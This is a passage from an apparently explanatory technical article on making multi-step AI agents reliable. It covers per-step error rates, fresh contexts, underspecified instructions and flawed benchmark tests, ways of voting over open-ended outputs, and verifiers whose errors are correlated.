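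The 40.4% error rate is far above the tolerable limit of 16.7% when noisy three-input majority gates count the votes, but below the limit of 50% when an ordinary program counts them. If all the wrong votes agree, accepting an answer once it leads by three votes gives the right answer 76% of the time on a step that follows an error. The 58.1% rate in computer use is above both limits, and the same voting rule would be right only 27% of the time.

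However, the error rate after a mistake does not matter when the goal is an error-free run, because the run has already failed at the first committed error. MAKER's formula requires a low error rate only at steps that follow a correct history. If the error rate at those steps is 3.0%, a lead of three votes would let through about one wrong step in 34,000, assuming that the rate is uniform and votes are independent. Self-conditioning is therefore only a minor problem for a system meant to make no errors, though it is a serious one for a system that has to keep working after them.

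The danger to an error-free run is an error rate that rises before any mistake has been made. Ruiqi Zhao observed such a rise in Qwen3-8B. Among runs with no mistakes in the first 18 steps, 1.8% failed in the next six when the task was 24 steps long, and 13.4% did when it was 48 steps long. If an agent's error rate grew by 0.1 percentage points per step, it would pass 50% after about 500 steps. From then on, if the wrong votes agreed, the wrong answer would be more likely to win, however large a lead the vote required.

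### Starting each step afresh

MAKER avoids this growth by giving every move a fresh, short context that contains no earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues found that Gemma3 12B kept an accurate total for longer when its context included only the most recent turns, and that including fewer turns worked better. When Ruiqi Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and asked for the remaining 24 steps as a new task, its error rates returned to about the level of a short task.

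Fresh contexts also stop a bad attempt from influencing the next one. Cheng and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b's accuracy gradually declined when it repeatedly revised its own answer, while a majority vote among answers it produced separately became steadily more accurate.

This works only if a short description of the current state contains everything the next step needs. The positions of the disks are enough in the Towers of Hanoi, and the latest total is enough when adding numbers. A half-finished software project has no equally simple description, so a summary may leave out something important. The description must also be correct, because a fresh context lowers the rate of new errors but doesn't repair errors already in the description. A new call that receives a wrong total will add the next number correctly and pass on another wrong total, and it can't check the total it received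 because it doesn't have the earlier numbers.

Fresh contexts also discard useful experience. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studies small models that repeat a tool call that has just failed, and points out that clearing the context removes the diagnosis of the failure along with the tendency to repeat the call. Duan and colleagues found that after agents had resolved one error, they resolved 76% of later errors of the same type but only 48% of other errors. Some of this difference may arise because certain types of error are easier to resolve, but some may come from learning that a fresh context would erase. Starting afresh can also make a step harder, as it did for GPT-5.2 in Checkers Jumping, where LEAD improved results by starting a few moves earlier.

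Restoring an agent to an earlier state may also fail because the agent can make the same mistake again. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the original fault would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In another 56, the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop was faulty, and the restored agent would have followed it again.

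## Steps with no well-defined correct output

A faulty task description is a different problem from a faulty step. A gate's truth table lists the correct output for every input, so what counts as an error is defined before anyone builds the gate. An agent's instructions are usually in English and often don't specify a single correct answer, in which case the per-step error rate has no definite value.

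### Three gaps in one instruction

Suppose the owner of a shop asks a coding agent for a function that removes duplicate customers from the mailing list.

An instruction to delete duplicate records has more than one reasonable reading. Two records might be duplicates if they have the same email address, or if they have the same name and postal address. If a couple shares an email address, matching by email deletes one of their records, while matching by name and postal address keeps both.

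A step may have several acceptable outputs. Once the owner has chosen to match by email, the function can have any sensible name and return the list in any order. Replicas that write different correct programs have made no errors, but a voting system has to recognise the programs as equivalent before it can count them as agreeing.

Correctness may also depend on something that nobody knows yet. If two records share an email address but have different postal addresses, the agent should keep the current address, but the database may not show which one that is. The owner may not have thought about couples, and may decide how to treat them only after noticing that some are missing from the new list.

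### What a vote returns

Redundancy can't determine which reading the owner meant, because every replica works from the same sentence. Suppose 70% of replicas match by email and 30% by name and postal address, and the owner meant name and postal address. A single replica produces the intended function 30% of the time, but choosing the first answer to lead by three votes produces it only 7% of the time, because voting favours the most common reading.

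The arithmetic is the same as for a hard step, but a better model might solve a hard step, whereas here the prompt lacks the necessary information. If 60% of the people who would write this instruction want to match by email, even an ideal model that always chose the likelier reading would satisfy only 60% of them. Over ten independent choices like this, it would match all of the user's intentions only 0.6% of the time, however many votes it took. The limit does not apply if the existing code or an earlier message settles the question.

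In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this. They deleted details from well-specified tasks and ran agents several times on each altered version. Of 233 altered versions of office tasks, 164 had no successful runs. In 18 of these, every run ended in the same unsuccessful state and the shortened instruction had become a different but complete task. For example, a request for all users aged 18 to 34 could become a request for all users. Replicas would probably agree on the answer to such a request, but the person who wanted the age limit would still get the wrong list.

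In these 18 cases, agents agreed on an unwanted result, but they did not necessarily choose the same reading of an ambiguous phrase. Pu and colleagues deliberately excluded instructions with several valid readings. But they found that a vague phrase can be more harmful than a missing one. Agents given a phrase such as "the file" often made a confident wrong assumption, while omitting the phrase entirely could make the gap easier to notice.

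### What agents recover by asking

An agent can get the missing information by asking the user, and several variants of SWE-bench now test this. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shortened the issue descriptions in SWE-bench Verified and gave the full versions to a language model that played the user. Agents that questioned the simulated user solved up to 74% more issues than agents that could not. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the score it got when given the full descriptions. But the models asked questions only when the prompt told them to.

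Later models still had difficulty deciding when to ask. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues had annotators put three to five gaps into each of 300 coding and database tasks. One task was to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of how quick a stop had to be. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks within three attempts when it had all the information, but 39.3% when it had to decide what to ask. On coding tasks, its success rate fell from 69.1% to 9.4%.

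An agent had to fill every gap to solve a task. Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. If it noticed each gap independently at that rate, it would find all four gaps in a typical task only 14% of the time. With only the task description and no access to the database, it found 11% of the gaps, so a round of questions before starting work would have missed most of them.

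*Don't Guess, Just Ask* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 341 requests for games, small apps and websites. The requests averaged 13 tokens, while the hidden documents describing what the user wanted averaged 193 separate requirements. In one experiment, GPT-5.6-Sol wrote code from the request alone, from a requirements document it had written without asking anything, or from one it had written after questioning a simulated user. The table gives the scores.

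| Type of software | Request alone | Requirements written without asking | Requirements written after asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 0.012 | 0.273 | 0.418 |
| Small apps | 0.451 | 0.543 | 0.943 |
| Websites | 0.271 | 0.384 | 0.659 |

Asking helped in all three areas, but the experiment may overstate what real users could contribute. A language model compiled the hidden requirements from materials that included the original benchmarks' grading criteria and tests, so the simulated user could supply details that the graders would later check.

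The simulated users' answers also affected the requirements documents, which Chen and colleagues scored from −1 (violated every hidden requirement) to 1 (covered them all). GPT-5.6-Sol averaged 0.84 when users answered precisely, 0.68 when they answered vaguely and 0.66 when they changed their minds.

Misunderstanding is only part of the difficulty of working with a user. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) compared coding tasks with complete instructions to the same tasks with a simulated user who revealed the requirements gradually. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of tasks with complete instructions and 26.7% with gradual ones. A language model identified the causes of failure across the failed runs of all five models. Misreadings and bad assumptions made up only about 14% of these causes, while programming mistakes and forgotten requirements each made up about a third.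 Another 12% were requirements that the simulated user had never mentioned.

*SWE-Together* (2026) replays 109 tasks from recorded coding sessions, with a simulated user who has the original user's aims. Stronger agents generally solved more of these tasks and needed fewer interventions.

### Tests that reject correct programs

A program can meet a software benchmark's task description and still fail its tests, because the tests may require something that the description leaves open. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of that benchmark's 500 problems. OpenAI chose problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the audited problems.

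In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required particular implementation details and rejected other correct solutions. In one problem, the task was to make a diagram tool read type hints, which are notes in code stating what kind of data a variable holds. The tests imported a function named get_annotation, which the description did not mention, so a correct solution failed if it used another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. The original fix for one problem resolved three issues in a mathematics library, but the description covered only one. Models often fixed that one and then failed the tests for the other two.

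A step with a faulty test or description can look like a hard step, because replicas keep failing it and more votes do not help. Some of the 64 SWE-bench Verified issues that all seven models failed in Shi and Assunção's study may therefore have had such defects.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents reviewed the tasks, with a researcher making the final judgment, and this review identified 200 broken tasks. Software engineers identified 249. Even reviewers who could see the reference solution and the tests did not always agree on whether a task was sound.

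Defective tasks can also make wrong programs count as right. The best models pass 80.3% of the public tasks, so if 30% are broken, they must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that check too little and accept incomplete solutions. Models may also have memorized details that the description leaves out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning included the name of a required parameter, recalled from the software's release notes.

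### Steps whose value appears later

Correctness is harder to define for an agent's intermediate steps than for a finished program. Suppose the agent searches the shop's code for an existing rule about duplicate customers. The search is useful if it finds a rule, but it isn't a mistake if it finds nothing.

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) includes a neutral label for steps that are reasonable but achieve little. Pairs of trained annotators labelled 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs as correct, neutral or incorrect. They agreed on 89.1% of steps before discussing their differences, but they had seen labels suggested by language models, which might have increased their agreement. A separate group labelled 100 of the runs without these suggestions, and its labels matched the final ones on 84.1% of steps.

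The best of 20 language models matched the human labels on 81.6% of steps and correctly identified the first error, or the absence of one, in 65.8% of runs. The two models that Fan and colleagues examined in detail had the most trouble classifying neutral steps, which they often labeled correct. According to Fan and colleagues, this is because the value of an exploratory step often becomes clear only later, for example when the agent uses what it found.

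Labelling rules can greatly change an error rate. Fan and colleagues mark every step that depends on an earlier mistake as incorrect until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. If an agent makes a mistake on its first step and then takes nine sound steps based on the result, their rule gives an error rate of 100%. The per-step error rate used in analyses of voting would be 10%, because it counts only new errors. When people disagree about 11% to 16% of labels, it is also hard to tell whether an agent's error rate is 1% or 3%.

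### Every handoff needs a brief

Splitting a task into smaller parts can create ambiguity that the original instruction did not have. Suppose the owner says to match customers by email, and a coordinating agent asks one agent to write the function and another to write the tests. If it tells both only to handle "duplicates", one may match by email and the other by name. Both agents have followed their instructions reasonably, but the function fails the tests.

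MAST, a taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems that Cemri, Pan and colleagues published in 2025, has a category for problems of specification and system design. Of the 1,642 annotated runs that Rong He (2026) analysed in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, 58.1% had a failure in this category. The category also includes agents that disobey clear instructions or repeat steps, so this figure is not the rate of ambiguous instructions.

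MAST's category for misalignment between agents applied to 53.3% of the runs. To estimate how often a single brief goes off target, Rong He counted the handoffs in 1,012 runs from five agent systems and fitted the formula

P(run has misalignment) = 1 − (1 − α)(1 − q)^h

where h is the number of handoffs, q is the chance that one brief goes off target, and α is a baseline for each agent system that does not depend on h. The estimate of q was 6.1%, or about one brief in sixteen. If briefs go wrong independently at that rate, ten briefs all stay on target 53% of the time, and a hundred do so 0.2% of the time.

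The true rate may be lower, because runs that go wrong tend to repeat themselves and log more handoffs. Evidence that misalignment rises with the number of handoffs comes almost entirely from one system, Magentic. The rate is about 2.3% of briefs when counting only runs in which agents drifted from the task or ignored another agent's input. Including runs in which agents disobeyed the task or an assigned role raises it to 5.6%. All these figures come from benchmark runs, not ordinary use, and none separates unclear briefs from clear ones that agents ignored.

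The paper also contrasts agent systems with von Neumann's circuits, where redundancy comes from copies of the same bit. When a coordinating agent divides a task, the other agents work on different parts, so a majority vote among their answers cannot correct an error. Several replicas could work on each part, but they would all receive the same brief.

Ambiguity in a brief is easier to remove than ambiguity in the user's request, because the receiving agent can usually get clarification from the agent that wrote the brief, without interrupting a person. MAKER avoids the problem because Meyerson and colleagues wrote a single brief for all of its steps, and that brief leaves only one correct move at each step.

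### Supplying the missing definition

Voting can still work if someone first decides what counts as correct. The shop owner could provide a test in which two customers share an email address and both must remain on the list. This would rule out matching by email, and replicas could then vote on how to write the function. Any case the tests leave out would still be ambiguous, and a test may require something the owner never wanted, as happened in the benchmarks that OpenAI audited.

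A formal specification states the requirements in mathematical language, which makes it possible to prove that a program meets them for every input. But a precise specification can still be wrong. "No two records in the result have the same email address" is precise, but a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require every email address in the original list to appear in the result.

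A proof does not show that the formula matches what the user wanted. *Eliciting Specifications* (2026) tested whether asking a simulated developer questions helped models write specifications in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The questions helped in some configurations but not all. Postconditions, which state what must be true when a program finishes, were the largest source of worse results.

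Asking questions leaves the user to define the correct output, and the user may not have an answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studied underspecified coding tasks and found that users could not answer some of the questions, and that asking more often stopped helping or made results worse. Questions also take up the user's time. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was waiting to help or that the user was a busy executive. Over 300 runs, it asked the waiting user 266 questions and the executive 124. The waiting user's answers raised its average score for partial progress by 25.6 percentage points, and the executive's raised it by 16.7.

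The agent also has to recognise when a question is necessary, and training can improve this. In Trinh and colleagues' experiments, training a 32-billion-parameter model to ask relevant questions also increased the number of tasks it completed. *CLEAT* (2026) trained an agent that asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions in one test set. Over clear and vague instructions together, its decision about whether to ask was wrong 16% of the time, compared with 0.22% for a single vote on one of MAKER's moves.

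Questions and specifications cannot fully settle a preference that the user has not yet formed. The owner might approve matching by email, see the new list, and then decide that couples should have separate entries. The function would then be wrong, even though it was correct under the first decision and no replica had made an error.

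## Voting when outputs rarely match

Even if the shop owner settles every question in advance, replicas that all write a correct function will seldom write it in the same words. A gate, by contrast, outputs a single bit, so any two correct outputs match and an odd number of votes always produces a majority. When the output is a program, a plan or a paragraph, every replica's output may be different.

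Voting works better when wrong answers differ from one another, as they did to some extent at MAKER's step 10,241. But correct answers that differ from one another also split the vote, so a mistake that several replicas share can win even when more replicas answered correctly.

### How correct answers split the vote

Suppose 60% of replicas write a correct program, but in 30 different forms that each appear 2% of the time, while the other 40% all write the same wrong program. A single replica is right 60% of the time, but in a plurality vote of 50 replicas where only identical programs count as the same answer, the wrong program gets about 20 votes and each correct form gets about one. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* proves that votes settle on the model's most likely answer. Here each form is a separate answer and the wrong program is the most likely one, so extra votes make it more certain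 to win.

Thirty is a small number of forms, since a program that involves five free choices between two options, such as whether to sort the list first, has 32.

If all 30 forms were counted as the same answer, the correct program would win 77% of the time with a required lead of three votes, and 98% with a lead of ten. Grouping only some of the forms may not be enough. Two groups of 15 would each get 30% of the votes and lose to the wrong program's 40%, so at least 21 forms must be in one group. That group must also exclude the wrong program. If every program were in a single group, choosing a member at random would be right 60% of the time, the same as not voting.

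### The cost of bundling decisions

Outputs can also fail to match when every decision has only one right answer, because a long output contains many decisions and any of them can be wrong. Meyerson and colleagues consider an output with m decisions, each right with probability p, so the whole output is right with probability p^m. They assume that the only alternative is one particular output with a single mistake, which has probability (1 − p)p^(m−1).

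The correct output is still p/(1 − p) times as likely as this rival, so voting works as well as before once enough samples match one or the other. But only a fraction p^(m−1) of samples do. Each output takes m times as much computation to produce and settles m times as many decisions. These two effects cancel, so the total computation grows by a factor of 1/p^(m−1). The table shows this factor for p = 0.99.

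| Decisions per output | Chance that the whole output is right | Cost of voting, relative to one decision per output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1 |
| 10 | 90% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 37% | 2.7 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 150 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 23,000 |

These costs assume the same required lead in every row. Larger bundles need a slightly smaller lead because there are fewer votes to win, but in a million-step task, raising the number of decisions per output from one to 1,000 only reduces the lead from four votes to three. Bundling ten decisions adds little cost by this formula, but if each decision had two equally good answers, there would be 1,024 correct outputs, and the sampled outputs would rarely match.

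### Grouping by meaning

One remedy is to group outputs that mean the same thing before counting them. *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal, 2026) does this with an embedding model, which converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A standard clustering algorithm then groups the lists, and the method returns the output whose list is nearest the centre of the largest group.

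With 256 samples from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, this method solved 70.1% of the short programming problems in HumanEval, compared with 66.0% for a sample chosen at random. On the mathematics problems in MATH500, it solved 63.9%, compared with 52.8%. On news summaries, it gained only about one point on a score of word overlap with a reference summary.

Whether two outputs count as the same now depends on the embedding model and the clustering algorithm, and both can be wrong. "Delete the older record" and "delete the newer record" share most of their words and may have similar embeddings. Ontalvilla and colleagues acknowledge that outputs with similar embeddings are not always equivalent. When they skipped the grouping and chose the output nearest the centre of all the samples, accuracy on MATH500 barely changed, which suggests that the groups did not separate different answers very well.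 The method was also less accurate when it compared whole solutions than when it compared only final answers, probably because the embeddings reflected how each solution was written.

A language model can do the grouping instead. Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* with an agent that operates websites. At each step, they sampled several proposed actions, had a model merge equivalent ones such as "N/A" and "Not found", and carried out the most common one. On WebArena-Lite, success rose from 38.8% with one sample per step to 43.2% with ten, and was 43.0% with twenty. On Online-Mind2Web, which has longer tasks on real websites, success fell from 22.6% with one sample to 15.1% with twenty.

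Lee and colleagues think the decline probably occurred because similar actions with different wording split the vote, which would mean the model failed to merge them. Hard steps could also have caused the decline, and the success rates are consistent with both explanations. The Online-Mind2Web figures also come from a single run in which another model judged success.

### Comparing what programs do

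Programs can be compared more directly, by running them. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically on every input, as *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) points out, so these methods compare them on a limited set of test inputs.

Jiang, Yi and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Voting*, sampled 50 programs per problem from three Gemini models. The same model then listed ten kinds of input, such as an empty list or a sorted list with duplicates, and wrote five examples of each. The researchers ran every program on all 50 inputs, recorded each output or type of error, and grouped programs with identical records. Their method returns the shortest program from the largest group that ran without errors, or from the largest group overall if every group had errors.

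They compared this with a stricter vote that discards every program that crashes on any input. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by each vote, and by taking the first program with valid syntax, at the models' lowest reasoning setting.

| Model | Problem set | First valid program | Strict vote | Grouping by behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | HumanEval+ | 97.0 | 75.0 | 98.8 |
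| Gemini 3 Flash | HumanEval+ | 96.3 | 64.6 | 95.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | HumanEval+ | 90.9 | 51.8 | 92.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | MBPP+ | 96.8 | 77.2 | 97.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | MBPP+ | 95.5 | 59.5 | 95.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | MBPP+ | 91.0 | 39.4 | 90.7 |

Strict voting did far worse than not voting. The main reason is that a single input the problem doesn't allow can crash every program, leaving none to choose from. Grouping by behaviour avoids this by counting a crash as a result. But it beat the first valid program in only three of the six rows, and never by more than two percentage points. These problems are easy for the models, so there was little room to improve.

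Whether two programs count as the same now depends on the test inputs. If the shop owner wants to ignore capitalisation in email addresses, a function that ignores it and one that doesn't will look identical unless a test list contains the same address capitalised in two ways. Jiang and colleagues found that the choice of inputs mattered more than the voting rule. With a fixed set of programs from Gemini 3 Flash, their method solved 97.2% of problems using the model's categorised inputs, 89.4% using random inputs, and 86.6% using only the examples in the problem description. For a given set of inputs, changing the voting rule changed the result by at most 1.4 percentage points.

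The inputs also have to be checked for validity. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) describes a system for olympiad programming problems in which a model writes several programs to check the inputs, and the system keeps an input if at least 75% of them accept it. This is a second vote, and all the checking programs could contain the same error if the model misreads the problem.

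Behavioural voting relies on the assumption that "correctness is singular while incorrectness is diverse" (*UCoder*, 2025). The programs with the same geometric mistake in Ron and colleagues' experiment are a counterexample. Jiang and colleagues found others across all 18 combinations of model, reasoning setting and problem set, where their method made a total of 119 errors in which a correct program was available but a wrong behaviour was more common. A single attempt at temperature zero was right in 88 of those cases.

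The largest group averaged about 26 of the 50 programs in these errors, compared with 38 to 48 normally, so its size gives some warning. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) proposes giving no answer when the largest group is below a chosen share of the samples. This would catch some shared mistakes, but it would also reject correct programs on problems where the model is inconsistent. A long task also can't continue past a step that has no answer.

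### Asking a model to choose

Prose, unlike code, can't be compared by running it on test inputs. In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) put all the sampled answers into one prompt and asked the model to select the most consistent. The model has to decide which answers agree, count them and choose one in a single reply.

With eight samples from Google's PaLM 2-L, this method was almost as accurate as exact voting on school mathematics problems, scoring 90.2% compared with 90.4%. On open-ended questions, which exact voting can't handle, it gave truthful answers 67.7% of the time, compared with 62.9% for a random sample. Shuffling the answers made little difference.

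With 16 samples, accuracy on the school mathematics problems fell. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model had difficulty with the longer prompt and did not count perfectly. Ontalvilla and colleagues found a similar decline in Llama 3.1 8B, which lost about two percentage points on HumanEval as the number of candidates grew. Newer models probably count better. But threshold theorems rely on more redundancy continuing to help, and here the component that compares the answers gets worse as the number of answers grows.

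Lee and colleagues also tried having a model choose the best action instead of the most common one. With five proposals per step on Online-Mind2Web, this raised success from 20.2% to 27.4%, but the model sometimes overruled a correct action that the proposals agreed on. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) reports that sampling more complete attempts at agent tasks made it more likely that at least one was right, but agents often failed to select the right one.

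### The output closest to the rest

Another method, minimum Bayes risk decoding, scores the similarity of every pair of outputs and chooses the output with the highest average similarity to the others. *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) points out that exact voting is the special case in which similarity is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise.

The result depends on the similarity score. In the example with 30 correct forms, suppose any two different correct forms have a similarity of 0.8. If the wrong program has a similarity of 0.6 to the correct ones, its average similarity is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.76, compared with about 0.72 for a correct program, so the wrong program wins. If its similarity to them is only 0.2, the averages are 0.52 for the wrong program and 0.56 for a correct one, so a correct program wins. A program can be wrong because of a single character, so a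 score based on the text is likely to rate wrong programs as similar to correct ones, as in the first case.

*Majority Voting for Code Generation* (Launer, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) measures the similarity of two programs by the number of test inputs on which they give the same output. Two correct programs that differ on one unusual input can then still add to each other's vote, whereas exact matching would put them in separate groups. With 64 samples from a small Qwen3 model, the method solved 41.2% of a set of contest problems, compared with 30.8% for an average sample. At least one of the 64 programs was correct on 48.9% of the problems. The test inputs came from the benchmark itself, so the result may be better than it would be with inputs written by a model.

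The most central output can also be a bad compromise. Suppose 45% of replicas plan a trip by car in both directions, 45% plan to fly both ways, and 10% plan to drive there and fly home. If similarity is the share of journeys that two plans have in common, the first two plans each have an average similarity of 0.50 across all replicas, and the third has 0.55. The third plan wins with the fewest votes, even though it leaves the car at the destination. *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit* (2026) also warns against always choosing the most central proposal. When at least two replicas of a software agent propose a code edit, its selection method instead counts how many of the other proposed edits are sufficiently similar to each one.

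### Voting on each part separately

A system could vote on each part of an output instead of comparing whole outputs, then assemble the winning parts. Parts have fewer possible values, so they match more often. But if the parts depend on each other, the assembled output may contradict itself.

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) illustrates this with a court of three judges. Under the law, a defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

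| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but one majority finds a contract, another finds a breach, and a third rejects liability. List and Pettit proved that this kind of problem also affects procedures other than majority voting. If a procedure treats all members equally and decides each question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question, then some combinations of consistent individual judgments will produce an incomplete or inconsistent set of collective ones.

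The same can happen to an agent that needs to free some space on a server with three copies of the customer list. One replica of the agent plans to keep only copy A, a second only copy B, and a third only copy C. Each plan is safe, but if the replicas vote on each copy separately, they decide two to one to delete it, and the shop loses the list.

A combination that nobody voted for can win even when its parts don't contradict each other. Pacuit's *Voting Theory and Fair Division* (2012) gives an example from Steven Brams, Marc Kilgour and William Zwicker in which 13 people vote on three proposals. Each proposal loses seven votes to six, so all three fail, although no voter opposed all three.

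Voting on the parts in order avoids many contradictions, provided that replicas see the earlier results. In MAKER, for example, each vote starts from the position that the previous one produced. After two copies of the customer list are gone, any sensible replica will keep the third. But the order then determines which copy survives, and the votes may still produce a result that every replica would have rejected. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each would agree only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different condition, so all three oppose the purchase, but every condition passes by two votes to one. If the group votes on the conditions first and accepts the conclusion that follows from them, it buys the device.

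Combining parts can be useful when they don't constrain each other. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) constructs answers that need not match any of the model's samples, and reports that these answers outperform the best choice among the samples. Launer and colleagues took the most common output for each test input separately, which can produce a set of outputs that no single program gives. They used these outputs only as a training target, which didn't require a working program, and got about the same results as with a real program's outputs.

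### Whether every task has small enough steps

A defender of voting could reply that outputs are open-ended because the steps are too large, and that every task can be cut into steps with only a few possible outputs. Meyerson and colleagues argue this more cautiously. At the lowest level, a model's work already consists of simple processor operations, and they hope that a useful division that still uses language exists somewhere between those operations and the whole task.

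Cutting an output into small pieces is always possible but does not by itself make voting useful. A program is a series of tokens, and a system could vote on them one at a time. With enough votes, each winning token would be the one to which the model gives the highest probability. A model without reasoning already produces that token at temperature zero, so voting would add nothing. Meyerson and colleagues also require that a correct answer to each step is likely to appear among the samples and that no wrong answer is more likely. The actions of a web agent are already small, and voting on them still failed on Online-Mind2Web.

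Some steps, such as choosing a strategy or the structure of a program, are also hard to divide because they determine the later steps. Meyerson and colleagues call these steps insights and expect them to need inexact matching, which may fail. In their multiplication experiment, they avoided matching by having agents vote for one of several numbered proposals. This turns any open-ended output into a choice among a few options, but the list has to include a good option and the voters have to recognise it. Both conditions may be much easier to meet for multiplication than for the design of a large program.

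The clearest successes are on tasks like the Towers of Hanoi, where each step needs only a short description of the current state. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) gives a less artificial example from ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. One agent looks for an object and passes on a single line, such as which countertop an egg is on, and that line contains nearly everything a second agent needs to finish the chore. In an online shopping task from the same paper, the first agent must summarise the products it found, and the second can't consider anything the summary omits.

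Nobody has shown whether large software projects or scientific research can be divided into steps that meet Meyerson and colleagues' condition.

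## Checkers that share the errors they check for

Voting depends on replicas whose outputs match. A verifier accepts or rejects one output at a time, so it can work even when every output is different. Proof checkers, test suites and language models can serve as verifiers.

Error-correcting codes, which protect stored and transmitted data, use a simple verifier. To send the bits 1, 0, 1 and 1, a sender can add a fifth bit that makes the total number of 1s even. If one bit flips, the total becomes odd and the receiver can detect the damage. The rule misses double flips, but it misses them regardless of what the message means. MAKER's rule against positions with a missing disk works in much the same way.

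Most agent outputs don't follow such a simple rule, so developers often have a language model check them. The checker has to understand the work, and may misunderstand it in the same way as the model that produced it. At MAKER's step 10,241, some replicas mistook the bottom disk in a list for the top one. A checker that read the list the same way would have approved their move.

### What a check is worth

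Two numbers describe a verifier. Its true acceptance rate, β, is the probability that it accepts a correct output. Its false acceptance rate, α, is the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, uses Bayes' rule to show how much an acceptance should raise confidence in an output:

odds of being correct after acceptance = odds before × β/α

In Aksu's example, a model is right 55% of the time, so the odds that an output is correct are 0.55/0.45, or 1.22. The verifier accepts 80% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones, so passing it multiplies the odds by four, to 4.89, and an accepted output is right 83% of the time. Passing a second check with the same acceptance rates multiplies the odds by four again if that check errs independently of the first. An output that passes five such checks is right 99.92% of the time.

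Aksu presents this as the counterpart of a threshold theorem. If β/α is above 1 and the checks err independently, enough of them can bring reliability as close to 100% as desired, and the number needed grows only logarithmically as the target error rate falls. At a ratio of exactly 1, an acceptance carries no information. Below 1, reversing the verdicts makes the verifier useful again. The threshold is this easy to meet because the analysis, like MAKER's, assumes that the ordinary software combining the verdicts makes no errors.

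Independent checks can make even a hard step reliable, which more votes cannot do. If the model gives the right answer only 40% of the time, five checks with these acceptance rates would raise the chance that the accepted answer is right to 99.85%.

Checking can also take fewer model calls than voting. In the example with 55% accuracy, a correct output passes all five checks only a third of the time, so the system needs 5.5 attempts on average, or 33 model calls including the checks. Aksu estimates that voting to the same standard takes about 1,400 calls, but that figure comes from a loose bound. A simple majority vote needs about 950, and first-to-ahead-by-k voting needs about 350. Checking therefore uses about a tenth as many calls as first-to-ahead-by-k voting, not the hundredth that Aksu suggests for voting.

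### When checks make the same mistakes

Now suppose the verifier never detects the mistakes in 20% of the model's wrong outputs and rejects all the other wrong ones. Its false acceptance rate is still 20%, but a wrong output that passes the first check will pass every later one. The table shows how often an accepted output is right, depending on which mistakes the checks share.

| Checks an output must pass | Checks err independently | Later checks repeat the first verdict | Checks share only their false acceptances |
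|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.0% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| 2 | 95.1% | 83.0% | 79.6% |
| 3 | 98.7% | 83.0% | 75.8% |
| 5 | 99.92% | 83.0% | 66.7% |

If later checks always repeat the first verdict, they add nothing. The results in the last column are worse because each check still rejects 20% of correct outputs at random, so every extra check removes correct outputs and none of the remaining wrong ones.

Zhao and colleagues give a formula for cases like these. Let ε be the model's error rate, let V be the probability that a check accepts a particular wrong output, and let U be the same probability for a particular correct one. After t checks, the odds that an accepted output is wrong are

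ε × (average of V^t) / ((1 − ε) × (average of U^t))

Two verifiers with the same average V can differ greatly in their average V^t, as the table shows. So a verifier's average error rates don't determine how well repeated checks will work.

When Zhao and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra check calculations, it accepted natural mistakes and planted ones at different rates. A developer who tests a verifier on planted mistakes may therefore misjudge how often it will accept the mistakes models make.

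Repeating a check can remove random mistakes in how a verifier reads the evidence, but Aksu proves that no series of verifiers using the same evidence can be more reliable than the best possible decision from that evidence. Exceeding that limit requires new evidence, for example from running a program instead of rereading it.

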